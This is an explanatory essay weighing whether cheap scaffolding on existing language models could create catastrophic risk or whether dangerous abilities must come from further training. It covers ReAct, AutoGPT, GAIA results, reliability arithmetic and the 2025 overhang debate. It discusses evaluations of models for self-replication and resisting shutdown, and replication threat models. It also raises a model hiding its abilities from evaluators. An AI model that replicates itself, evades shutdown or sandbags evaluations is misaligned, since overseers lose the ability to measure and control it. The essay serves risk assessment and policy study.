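# Could cheap scaffolding on existing AI models create catastrophic risk, or must the models themselves become more capable?

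## What scaffolding is and what is in dispute

A large language model is a trained network that takes a passage of text and produces a plausible continuation. On its own it cannot open a file, run a program or keep a record of earlier work. Scaffolding is the ordinary software that people write around a model so that its text can trigger actions like these. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey that governments commissioned, gives the example of connecting an AI system to a calculator so that it does better at arithmetic.

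People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI disagree about how much scaffolding can increase a model's abilities. Training a leading model takes a large company and a great deal of money, while one programmer can write a scaffold in a few days. If a clever enough scaffold could make an existing model catastrophically dangerous, rules on training new models would come too late, because the model it needs is already available. Oversight should focus on training runs if the dangerous abilities have to come from training.

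The *underlying model* is the trained network that a scaffold calls. An *agent* is a model and a scaffold that act in steps and can use the result of each step to choose the next. Many engineers say *harness* or *wrapper* instead of scaffold. Some writers use "scaffold" only for the prompts and tool definitions that exist before a run, and "harness" for the program that carries out the run. But as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, the running program keeps rebuilding those prompts and definitions, so the distinction does not hold in practice.

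### From model to agent

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call to a model as the limiting case of an agent, one that answers once and stops. Other agents differ by calling the model repeatedly, with something new in the prompt each time. The best-known pattern for doing this is ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), introduced by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *ReAct*.

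A small Python program might have a function that averages a list of numbers. The function crashes when the list is empty, and the program's owner wants it to return zero instead.

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the request and a description of the permitted actions: run a command, edit a file, finish.
2. The model produces a line or two of reasoning (look at the failure first) and then a request to run the program's tests. The request is only text. The scaffold picks it out, runs the tests on a real machine and captures the output, which reports a division by zero.
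3. The scaffold appends the reasoning, the request and the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The text now ends in an error message, and a plausible continuation is a request to open the file with the averaging function in it.
4. With the file's contents in the prompt, the model produces an edit that returns zero for an empty list. The scaffold writes it to disk.
5. The model requests another test run and every test passes. On the next call it produces the "finish" action, and the loop stops. If it never produced that action, a limit on steps or spending would stop the loop instead.

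The model is *frozen* throughout, meaning that its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same and only its input text changes. In Yao and colleagues' notation, the context at step *t* is the history of observations and actions, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), and the agent picks its next action from a policy π(a_t | c_t). ReAct enlarges the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action in L, called a "thought", has no effect on the outside world and yields no observation, but it is added to the context and so influences later actions.

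ReAct, a scaffold that prompts a model to interleave thoughts with actions, beat systems trained specially for the tasks by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its prompts contained only one or two worked examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the gains in ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and found that interleaving thoughts with actions was not the cause. Even with a scaffold this simple, it is hard to tell which part improves performance.

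### The parts of a scaffold

The averaging example already has instructions and tools, but both can be much more extensive. Instructions may include role descriptions and "skills", which are written procedures for particular kinds of task. Tools may include a web browser, a search engine or a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Memory is harder because a model can take in only so much text at once, its *context window*, and a long job overflows it. The scaffold can drop the oldest steps, save notes to files and fetch them later, or replace the history with a summary (*compaction*). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness entirely by this role, which is to give the model, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

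Many scaffolds also prompt for a plan, a list of smaller goals that the model revises as results come in. Others give parts of the task to other models or to fresh copies of the same one. *Beyond the Model* (2026) notes that such subagents can help to break a problem down but add coordination overhead. A scaffold can also sample several answers to the same question and choose among them by majority vote or with a *verifier*, which is any check that distinguishes correct work from incorrect work, such as the tests in the averaging example. With a reliable verifier, a model that is usually wrong can still be useful, because the scaffold can discard the wrong answers.

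### Where scaffolding shades into training and computing

*Post-training* is any training after the first large run on text, such as reinforcement learning on tasks. It changes the model's weights, so it is not scaffolding. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) likewise describes a harness as engineering around the model, not a modification of it.

The line between scaffold and model is clear in principle, but training can blur it. Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, and an 8-billion-parameter model then beat every prompting method they tried on a 62-billion-parameter one. Training had moved part of what the scaffold's prompt did into the weights. Companies can go further and train models inside their own scaffolds, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues observe in a 2026 analysis of scaffold effects. The *International AI Safety Report* does not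 draw the line consistently. It defines "inference-time enhancements" as techniques that leave the underlying model unchanged, but elsewhere lists fine-tuning, a form of training, among them.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a scaffold from the effect of extra computing at the time of use. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a *token budget* is the number of tokens a model may use on a task. A new scaffold nearly always changes how many tokens the agent uses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to stop and report its difficulties. The scaffolded agent used more tokens than the plain version in every comparison on two benchmarks, and on one of them four scaffolds ranked in the same order by average score as by average cost. Extra computing may therefore explain part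 of the gain. Better performance could also increase token use, since an agent that gets further has more left to work on.

*Elicitation* is the broader effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, scaffolds or light training. An *overhang* is ability that existing models have not yet shown but could with better elicitation.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

These ideas reached the public in the spring of 2023. In late March, as VentureBeat reported, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which called OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, with internet access and a memory. When a user typed in a goal, the program had GPT-4 list tasks, put them in order, carry them out and add new ones. AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars, a rough measure of interest on the code-sharing site GitHub, on April 21, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. BabyAGI, a similar program,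 came from a venture capitalist who had GPT-4 write the code. Fortune (2023) reported that it could plan and run a campaign to grow a Twitter following.

Some of the alarm was about how little skill this took. Someone quickly set up ChaosGPT, a version instructed to destroy humanity. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi judged the programs harmless for the moment. He argued that people would turn models into agents whatever anyone advised, so it was better to encounter weak agents now than to have someone wrap a far more capable model later and suddenly produce a dangerous agent. He also expected that years of public experimentation with wrappers would supply much of what the systems lacked.

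Zvi could find almost nothing that AutoGPT had accomplished beyond some market research, and users complained that it lost focus or got stuck in loops. Yao and colleagues had already seen ReAct agents repeat the same thoughts and actions without getting any further. In November, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious, such as finding a figure in a clinical trial register, sorted into three levels by the number of steps and tools involved.

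| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average time, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 min |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 min |
| GPT-4 with plugins picked by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 min |
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 min |

AutoGPT did somewhat better than the bare model on the easiest questions and worse on the next level, and took forty times as long. Plugins clearly helped GPT-4 when a person chose them, but most of that gain disappeared when GPT-4 ran the whole loop by itself. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings were at fault, so the result may count against one early scaffold more than against scaffolding in general. By 2025 the best agents in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached about 65% on GAIA's public questions, but they had both newer models and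 newer scaffolds, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

Safety researchers had meanwhile tested scaffolded models for dangerous abilities. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, put the model in a simple loop in which it could run code and delegate to copies of itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model was ineffective at making money, copying itself and protecting itself from shutdown or failure. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues then built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to setting up another language model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warned against treating this as the limit of what the models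 could do, because someone could build a better scaffold around the same weights or fine-tune them.

### The two theses

The *scaffolding thesis* is that adding some scaffold to at least one existing model would produce a system with an ability that poses a pivotal risk. The scaffold must be cheap enough for people outside the leading AI companies to build and run, and it must leave the model's weights unchanged. The ability must also be one that the model does not show under the scaffolds in ordinary use.

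The *training thesis* is that no such scaffold exists, and that systems will gain abilities of that kind only after further training has put most of what those abilities require into the weights. A scaffold may still be necessary to use them.

A *pivotal risk* is a danger large enough to change humanity's long-run prospects. More convincing spam does not qualify. Four abilities would:

- Automating AI research. A system that could do the work of AI researchers could help train its own successors, and at that point the two theses start to run together.
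- Self-sustaining replication. Kinniment and colleagues describe an agent that earns money, buys computing power, installs its own weights and scaffold on new machines and changes course when a strategy fails. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains the worry: once copies spread this way, shutting down a server no longer stops them.
- Cyberattack on a scale that disables services whole societies depend on.
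- Help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Here a human supplies the intent and the system supplies missing expertise.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Passing a short test of one of these abilities demonstrates much less than that.

Both theses are about "existing models", and the models that phrase refers to change over time. In 2023 it meant GPT-4. In a discussion that June under the post *Scaffolded LLMs*, one commenter gave better than even odds that GPT-4 with the right scaffold would reach roughly human-level general intelligence. Another reply gave a 5 to 25 percent chance that better scaffolding would get there, or at least produce a self-improving system that would. Those were guesses about general intelligence, not catastrophe,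 and an answer for GPT-4 would not settle the question for later models.

A third participant thought scaffolding alone was unlikely to suffice but would probably boost capabilities a great deal. Some still hold this intermediate view, that scaffolds multiply the capabilities a model already has. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) states that the underlying model largely determines which tasks a system can complete, and that the scaffold helps to explore the limits of what the model can do.

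Suppose a task has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With a perfect verifier and one retry per step, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 82%. For a model that gets each step right only half the time, the same scaffold raises success on the whole task from about one in a million to about one in three hundred. That is a far larger multiple, but the system still fails almost every time. Real scaffolds do worse than this because verifiers are imperfect and, as *Scaffolded LLMs* notes, multiple calls to language models tend to go wrong in the same way. So on the intermediate view, either thesis could be true of a given model, depending on how close it already is to being able to do the task.

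### Three questions

Much of the arguing runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Hardly anyone denies that scaffolding sometimes raises performance. People disagree about how much it helps, on which tasks and for which models. Researchers often express the improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Another measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

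The dispute is over whether scaffolding can push an otherwise safe model past a danger threshold. The size of a benchmark gain alone does not settle this, because the model may have started far below the threshold or just short of it.

Whether outsiders can afford scaffolding matters because many proposed rules use training compute as a stand-in for risk. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that this works less well if users can add capability after release. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven agent systems, most of them for coding, and found that the smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code. Mini-SWE-Agent's developers report scores on a standard test of fixing software in the same range as systems a thousand times its size, though with different models and at different dates. Running a scaffold can still be expensive.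 In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, one pass through 165 GAIA questions cost $73 with OpenAI's small o4-mini model under one scaffold and $1,686 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 under another. A scaffold that needs thousands of attempts at a much harder task could be free to copy but too expensive for a small group to run.

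## The argument that scaffolding on existing models could be enough

The case for the scaffolding thesis starts from a model that can do many small pieces of work fairly well. It has four premises:

1. Composition: a scaffold can combine steps that a model can do into tasks that it cannot do in one go.
2. Reliability: checks and retries can stop errors from piling up over a long task.
3. Overhang: existing models still hold large gains that better scaffolds would bring out.
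4. Spread: so many people can look for those gains that somebody will find them, and nobody can take back a model once its weights are public.

The thesis follows if all four hold and the gains are large enough to push at least one model past a danger threshold. Composition and reliability are claims about what is possible, and neither establishes how much a cheap scaffold would improve a model. Different writers contributed parts of the argument, many of them in 2023, when AutoGPT had made scaffolds a popular subject.

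### Composition

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer performs a huge number of operations in parallel, but the layers run one after another. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the network can complete in one pass when each step depends on the one before.

Suppose a model is told which of five cups hides a ball and must work out where the ball ends up from a written list of swaps. The effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the ball. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem in a single pass for lists of every length, whatever its weights. The problem becomes trivial if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap and reads it back before the next.

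In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much this adds in a slightly idealised transformer using *chain of thought*, the practice of having a model write intermediate steps before its answer. For an input of *n* tokens, the gain is small if the number of steps grows only like log *n*. If the number of steps is proportional to *n*, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, such as the five cups. If it can grow as a polynomial in *n* (*n*² or *n*³, say), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual formal standard for a tractable problem.

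Dale Schuurmans proved a similar result that year for a real model in a scaffold. He connected a Google model to an external memory and showed that, with the right prompts and no further training, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

These results rule out the objection that a scaffolded system has the same limits as a single pass of its model, but they establish much less about what any particular system will do. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem concerns weights chosen to suit the problem, which training may never find. Schuurmans did use a trained model, but each step was a simple lookup that a small circuit could also do. What a universal machine can do in practice depends on the program someone writes for it. Similarly, a scaffold could contain a complete chess engine and call the model only to announce the move. There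 is therefore no ceiling in principle on what a model plus a scaffold can do, but the scaffolding thesis requires a cheap scaffold, and the theorems do not show whether a cheap one would be enough.

Current models routinely write out their intermediate reasoning, so chain of thought is already part of the baseline that a new scaffold has to improve on.

*Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* (Beren Millidge, 2023) compares a language model to a computer's processor, except that the model operates on text instead of bits. The prompt is like working memory, and the scaffold is like the program. A vector database, which stores passages so that software can find them by similarity of meaning, is like the disk, and the rules for fetching passages are like the controller that manages memory. Millidge thought that with GPT-4, models might have become reliable enough and good enough at following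 instructions for such programs to work on a large scale. Also in spring 2023, Seth Herd compared a bare language model to a person who speaks fluently but has no executive function or memory of past episodes. He expected scaffolds to supply these faculties, which would then strengthen one another.

Neither picture requires a brilliant model, and people often defend both by analogy with organisations. An aircraft maker can design and build an airliner, which no single employee could do alone, because it divides the work, writes down procedures and has people check one another.

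An older example shows a limit of the analogy. In the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous logarithm tables for the French state. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into long lists of additions and subtractions, and several dozen clerks, many of them reportedly unemployed hairdressers, did the sums. The clerks needed to know hardly any mathematics because the first two groups had already done the difficult work.

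In a scaffold, either the programmer or the model has to do the hard part, which is breaking the task into steps. If the programmer does it, the system can go only about as far as the programmer understands the task. For a pivotal ability, the programmer would already have to know roughly how to automate AI research. If the model does it, then good decomposition is itself one of the steps the model must be able to do, so we can't simply assume that the model can do every step. Human organisations also have other advantages. Employees learn on the job in ways that a frozen model with a file of notes may not, and they differ from one another, whereas copies of one model share its blind spots.

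The objection may be too strong when applied to research. Much research combines ideas that are already published, sometimes in neighbouring fields. A system that can cheaply search a whole literature and test many combinations could make up for mediocre judgement, at least where each test is quick and gives a clear result. But choosing which question deserves a year of work is harder to break into small steps, and scientists rarely write down how they do it.

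### Reliability

A processor can run a program of a billion steps because each step almost never fails. Language models fail far more often per step, and their errors, which compounded over twenty steps in the earlier example, do more damage over a hundred.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, any uncorrected error is fatal, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Now suppose that a perfect verifier checks each step and the scaffold allows three tries. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which has probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, so the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − 0.000125)¹⁰⁰, or about 98.8%. Because most steps pass the first time, the system makes only about 105 tries on average, compared with 100 without checking.

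If a model succeeds on each try with probability *p*, and the scaffold allows up to *k* independent tries on each of *n* steps, the chance of finishing is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ⁿ. Because *k* is an exponent, this chance rises quickly with extra tries. A model that succeeds on only half its tries has a 98.8% chance of finishing a 100-step task if it is allowed 13 tries per step, and it needs an average of about 200 tries in total.

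This is the best argument for taking scaffolds seriously, since an improvement from 0.6% to 98.8% would look like a new ability from outside. But the improvement depends heavily on how reliable the verifier is and how often the model succeeds at the hardest step.

| Chance of success per try | What the scaffold does | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | One try, no check | 0.6% |
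| 95% | Three tries, picks one at random | 0.6% |
| 95% | Three tries, takes the majority answer | 48% |
| 95% | Three tries, verifier passes one wrong try in ten | 59% |
| 95% | Three tries, perfect verifier | 98.8% |
| 95% on 99 steps, 0.1% on one | Three tries, perfect verifier | 0.3% |

Three tries are no better than one without a way to tell good work from bad. Majority voting can partly substitute for this when answers are short enough to compare, but the 48% figure depends on the model's errors being independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time, voting will select that mistake.

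Shared errors also limit what retries can achieve, even with a perfect verifier. Suppose that, on average, one step in a hundred is of a kind the model always gets wrong, and that its other errors are random. Retries can fix the random errors, but the chance that a 100-step task contains no step the model always gets wrong is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The average success rate per step could still be 95%, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether retries will work.

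The bottom row of the table shows the effect of a single bottleneck. If one necessary step succeeds once in a thousand tries, three tries per step limit the whole task's chance of success to about 0.3%, however good the model is at everything else. A scaffold could keep retrying that step, but it would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That is feasible if each try costs a few cents and a program can check the result in a second, but not if each try takes a week in a laboratory or alerts the target of an attack.

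Some scaffolds do not work on tasks without feedback. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, looked for strong published agents to compare with its own. Two well-known designs, Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search, were unsuitable because both require an agent to submit several answers and receive feedback on each. METR's tasks did not allow that, and most dangerous projects would not either.

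The pivotal risks differ a good deal in how easily results can be checked. An attacker can often test a software exploit on a private copy of the target, and a replicating agent can check whether its new server is running. AI research has some quick measurements, such as a model's error on held-out text, but no quick check on whether a research direction is worth pursuing. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would have to do slow physical experiments to find out whether the advice was right. The reliability premise is therefore weak for any of these abilities as a whole, though it is strong for some parts of some of them.

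The arithmetic can also understate how often the unassisted agent succeeds. Few real tasks have 100 steps that must all go right the first time, and an agent that sees an error message may fix its earlier mistake. In such cases, the unassisted agent already succeeds more than 0.6% of the time, and a more elaborate scaffold has less to add.

### Overhang

Composition and reliability matter much only if people have not yet found the best ways to use existing models. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" (quoted in Willison 2023). He thought that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what the model could do, so nobody knew the full range of possible misuse either. Clark (2025) wrote of an overhang again in *Import AI 438*, this time in computer security.

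Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made an economic version of this argument in 2023. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents built from those models, and if agents mattered for overall performance, a small extra investment could produce a large jump in performance. He called such a neglected field "dry tinder". As the commercial rewards grew, investment would increase quickly and people would make the easy improvements all at once.

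Christiano also guessed that speeding AI up by one day now, through better agents, would slow it down by about half a day later, because somebody would have made the same improvements later anyway. This implies that about half of the progress people fail to make on agents today would be made up by faster progress later. He was sympathetic to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days for the later slowdown.

He chose a positive number because neglected fields can expand quickly. If every input to AI sped up by a day, AI would arrive exactly one day sooner, so the average time returned across all inputs must be zero. Inputs that already receive enormous investment, such as chip manufacturing, fall below that average, and neglected ones fall above it. He made clear that the half-day is a guess.

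Christiano concluded that agents were worth studying early, partly because he thought they were a relatively safe way to build powerful AI. He thought a day at the time of very powerful AI was worth perhaps twice as much as a day in 2023, so getting half a day back then would roughly make up for losing one in 2023. He also wrote that if existing models could already be transformative with the right agent design, by far the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down progress beyond GPT-4.

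The argument assumes that existing models have abilities that better scaffolding could unlock, which one commenter under Christiano's post doubted. The commenter had looked for some time for a non-contrived task on which handing parts of the problem to subprocesses beat writing a good prompt, and knew of none. Christiano himself gave about even odds that this kind of decomposition would ever help as much as chain of thought had. The commenter also expected companies to develop agents more by training models directly on complicated tasks than by improving scaffolds.

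The sudden jump that some people expected from AutoGPT did not come. The post *Scaffolded LLMs* had treated scaffolded models as a likely path to human-level general intelligence, though it called this a very strong assumption, made for the sake of discussion. *What is scaffolding*, an introductory explainer, describes the hope that progress on scaffolds would rapidly improve language models and perhaps even produce general intelligence, and says this has not yet happened. It treats the limits of scaffolding as unknown. It gives the company Conjecture as an example of a group still pursuing scaffolds as an alternative to larger models.

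### The 2025 dispute over how much is left

Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at Conjecture, renewed the overhang argument in October 2025 in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, posted on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after its release, by prompting it better, building scaffolds and inspecting its internals. Companies have since hurried from each model to the next without fully exploring what the last one could do, so Alfour expected the newest models to have many abilities that nobody had yet seen.

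He was most worried about safety policies that set a red line and test models against it. If tests miss much of what a model can do, its abilities may be far past the line by the time a test shows it getting there. He thought people would underestimate these abilities because they tend to treat unknowns as if they did not exist.

The most detailed reply estimated that the overhang had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which teaches it to use abilities that users previously had to draw out with prompts and scaffolds. Companies had done a great deal of this training, and another commenter said that xAI had used about as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the model's first training run. If training has already produced the easy gains, there are fewer left for scaffolding to provide.

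The same reply offered a way to bound what remains. It starts from how well models do on tasks that companies train on heavily, such as coding, and assumes, pessimistically, that better elicitation could bring them to the same level on messier work whose results are hard to check. The commenter did not find the resulting bound too frightening. The method's weak point is that somebody has to decide what level of messy work corresponds to a given level of coding, which the commenter conceded is not trivial.

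Another possibility was to use far more computing on each task. The commenter guessed that this might produce abilities 6 to 12 months earlier than otherwise, but at a much higher and somewhat impractical cost. Someone else in the thread objected that a model that already uses its computing fairly well could still have a lot of room to improve. The objection is logically fair, but it gives no evidence that this room exists.

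The participants also disagreed over coding agents. Alfour argued that commercial products such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code do much better than the models on their own, mainly because of scaffolding. A critic responded with results from SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with a minimal scaffold that only let it run commands, compared with 74% for the better result. Alfour replied that the products exist for a reason. The critic noted that companies advertise SWE-bench scores when they release models but not when they release coding products, and took this to mean that scaffolds matter little on such tests. Both could be right, since a product can be much more pleasant and useful than the model alone without solving many more test problems.

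The same critic noted that METR had worked hard to improve its scaffolds on its own tasks and had outperformed many commercial scaffolds of the time, some of which were worse than very basic designs. Even so, the work had achieved little compared with waiting six months for companies to release models with better post-training. The critic inferred that even the best scaffold from three years later would probably not have changed METR's results drastically. Later tests support this inference, at least for coding products, which METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes as probably no better than METR's own scaffolds.

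This is good evidence about the relative size of the gains from scaffolding and training, but it does not quite refute the scaffolding thesis. A scaffold could be worth less than six months of training progress and still push a model past a dangerous threshold, if the model was already within six months of it. But METR's experience suggests that the period in which a scaffolded old model is dangerous and a plain new one is not would be short.

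The evidence is also nearly all about software, where companies have worked hardest. Several commenters thought that more could still be gained in other areas. Models made strange mistakes in Vending-Bench, a test in which they run a simulated vending business, and in AI Village, where they pursue goals by operating a computer. One participant saw such mistakes much less often in Claude Code and blamed the difference largely on poor elicitation. That participant quoted Anthropic's report on Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop. The report attributed many of the model's mistakes to a need for more scaffolding, but it counted "additional tools and training" as scaffolding, so the quotation supports the training thesis about as well. Another commenter suspected that models are simply worse at operating a computer than at coding.

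One commenter tentatively suggested, as a new argument, that the overhang might grow as models improve. Current elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system, such as one that hid its abilities. They might fail gradually, in ways that look like ordinary poor performance. The scores on coding tasks would then be too low, which would undermine the proposed bound.

Alfour's critics pressed him to name a concrete task that current models fail at but could do with a general scaffold. He listed methods (prompting, fine-tuning, interpretability, scaffolding and sampling) and predicted that in three years people would know how to do much more with the same models, as had happened over the previous three. This didn't persuade the critic who had asked. In that person's experience, models failed at hard bugs and unfamiliar code because their reasoning was shallow, and when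 a prompt did help them succeed, a human had often put a good part of the solution into it.

Another commenter made the challenge more like an experiment by asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people elicited their capabilities as well as possible. That test would separate the two views better than a list of methods does. It would have to exclude fine-tuning, which Alfour counted among his methods, because fine-tuning changes the weights. His overhang therefore includes gains that don't support the scaffolding thesis.

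### Spread

The last premise is that many people will try, which raises the chance of success much as retries do. Suppose each attempt to build a dangerous scaffold had one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. With 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. That many attempts is plausible, because scaffolds are cheap to write and easy to copy, and models can now help improve their own scaffolds.

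Real attempts are far from independent, though, because people copy the same public designs and run them on the same few models. If those models lack something essential, all the attempts will fail. Tinkerers also need a way to tell whether one scaffold is better than another. Coding has plenty of tests for this, but nobody can cheaply and discreetly test whether a scaffold could take down a country's power grid, and someone who improves a scaffold on ordinary benchmarks may learn little about whether it could.

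Releasing a model's weights publicly makes mistakes harder to undo. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and withdraw it if someone discovers a dangerous scaffold, but it can do neither with copies that people have downloaded. Alfour hoped that by the time of any pause in AI development, society would be able to roll back to safer models where necessary. Someone replied that rollback is impossible for open models close to the frontier.

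Even the commenter who thought the overall overhang had not grown made an exception for biological weapons. The commenter thought it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation effort could make models much more helpful to someone building such a weapon, and that open models are therefore more dangerous than they look, though this did not necessarily mean they do more harm than good. Elicitation in this sense can include fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can attempt, so the worry about open models does not depend on scaffolding alone.

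A safety test before release has to cover every scaffold that people will write afterwards. Alfour argued that evaluators would need to be better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or even ten years, and it is hard to see how any evaluator could show that. But newer models will also overtake the old one. Ten years on, an attacker would probably have something stronger to download, and defenders would have stronger systems too. A model that can't be recalled is most worrying in the first months after its release, when it is still near the frontier and people are trying out all the scaffolds they built for its predecessors. Alfour expected many of those scaffolds to work on the new model.

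## The argument that dangerous ability must be trained into the model

Retries can rescue a step that a model gets right once in a thousand tries, as long as each try is cheap and easy to check. They are useless for a step the model never gets right. People who hold the training thesis think that every project dangerous enough to count as a pivotal risk contains steps of this kind. Their argument runs as follows:

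1. Dangerous projects contain steps that existing models cannot do, however often they try.
2. A scaffold arranges the abilities a model already has. It cannot supply a missing one.
3. Training can supply missing abilities, so the danger will arrive with newly trained models.

### Steps that never succeed

A project fails if one necessary step never succeeds, but testing can't prove that a success rate is exactly zero. After *N* failures in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*N*. A thousand failures are compatible with a success rate of one in 500, and at that rate someone who tries 1,500 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

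The success rate also depends on what is in the prompt. A model may fail a thousand times when it has only a description of the problem, then succeed on the first try when the scaffold adds the right page of a manual. A test therefore measures a model under one scaffold. Failing it shows that the model would fail under every scaffold only if no scaffold can supply what the model lacks.

### What tools and decomposition can supply

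Taken literally, that claim is false. A model whose training data end in January cannot know about a software flaw published in March, however many times it retries, but it can look the flaw up with a search engine. A model that cannot work through a hundred thousand logical constraints in text can often translate them into the input format of a solver, a program built for such problems.

Decomposition can also replace a step that a model can't do with steps that it can. If a language model tries to multiply two 20-digit numbers in a single step, it will nearly always get the answer wrong. Long multiplication breaks the problem into 400 single-digit products and a few hundred additions, and a model can do each of these correctly almost every time.

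The claim that dangerous ability must be trained into the model has to be narrower, because a scaffold can supply a missing ability if somebody has already built it as software, if a person will do the work for hire, or if the task breaks down into steps the model can do. Many abilities still fit none of these cases, including judging which research questions are worth pursuing.

The model also has to recognise when a tool would help and state the problem in a form the tool can use. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-4 lost most of its gain from plugins when it had to carry out the whole process itself.

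Some tools are trained models, such as the networks that predict protein shapes. If a scaffold connects one of these to a language model, the new ability did come from training, but that training is already finished. This counts in favour of the scaffolding thesis if the concern is what outsiders could assemble today.

### Whether training adds abilities or draws them out

Training has a good record of producing more capable systems. Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, beat its predecessor in practically every category. It is less clear whether each round of training adds new abilities to the weights.

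Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour the model already has. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from early 2025, he compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which teams arrive with a new chassis and engine, and the best ones then gain more from aerodynamics during the year than from one chassis to the next. His group raised a small model's average score from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining, the initial large training run on text.

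Lambert's best evidence comes from mathematics. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned models on as many as 14.3 million worked examples. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems produced much higher scores on the same test. A few thousand problems seem too few to teach that much mathematics, so the models had probably learned most of it already. Lambert accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

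If reinforcement learning mainly makes rare good behaviour common, that supports the scaffolding thesis, because a scaffold with a verifier could find the same behaviour by sampling many answers and discarding the bad ones. Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem once in 500 tries. Training might reduce that to two tries, while a scaffold would need about 500 on average, which takes more compute per problem but doesn't require changing the weights.

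Training has an advantage over scaffolding when the model's output can't be checked at the time of use. A company can build an expensive check once, train the model against it, and hope that the improvement carries over to work that nobody can check, whereas a scaffold needs the check every time it runs. How well the improvement carries over is disputed, and some of the sceptics discussed below think it carries over badly.

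### The bitter lesson

Another argument against relying on scaffolds comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which always helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses far more computing through the general methods of search and learning.

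Chess and Go both followed this pattern, about 20 years apart. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

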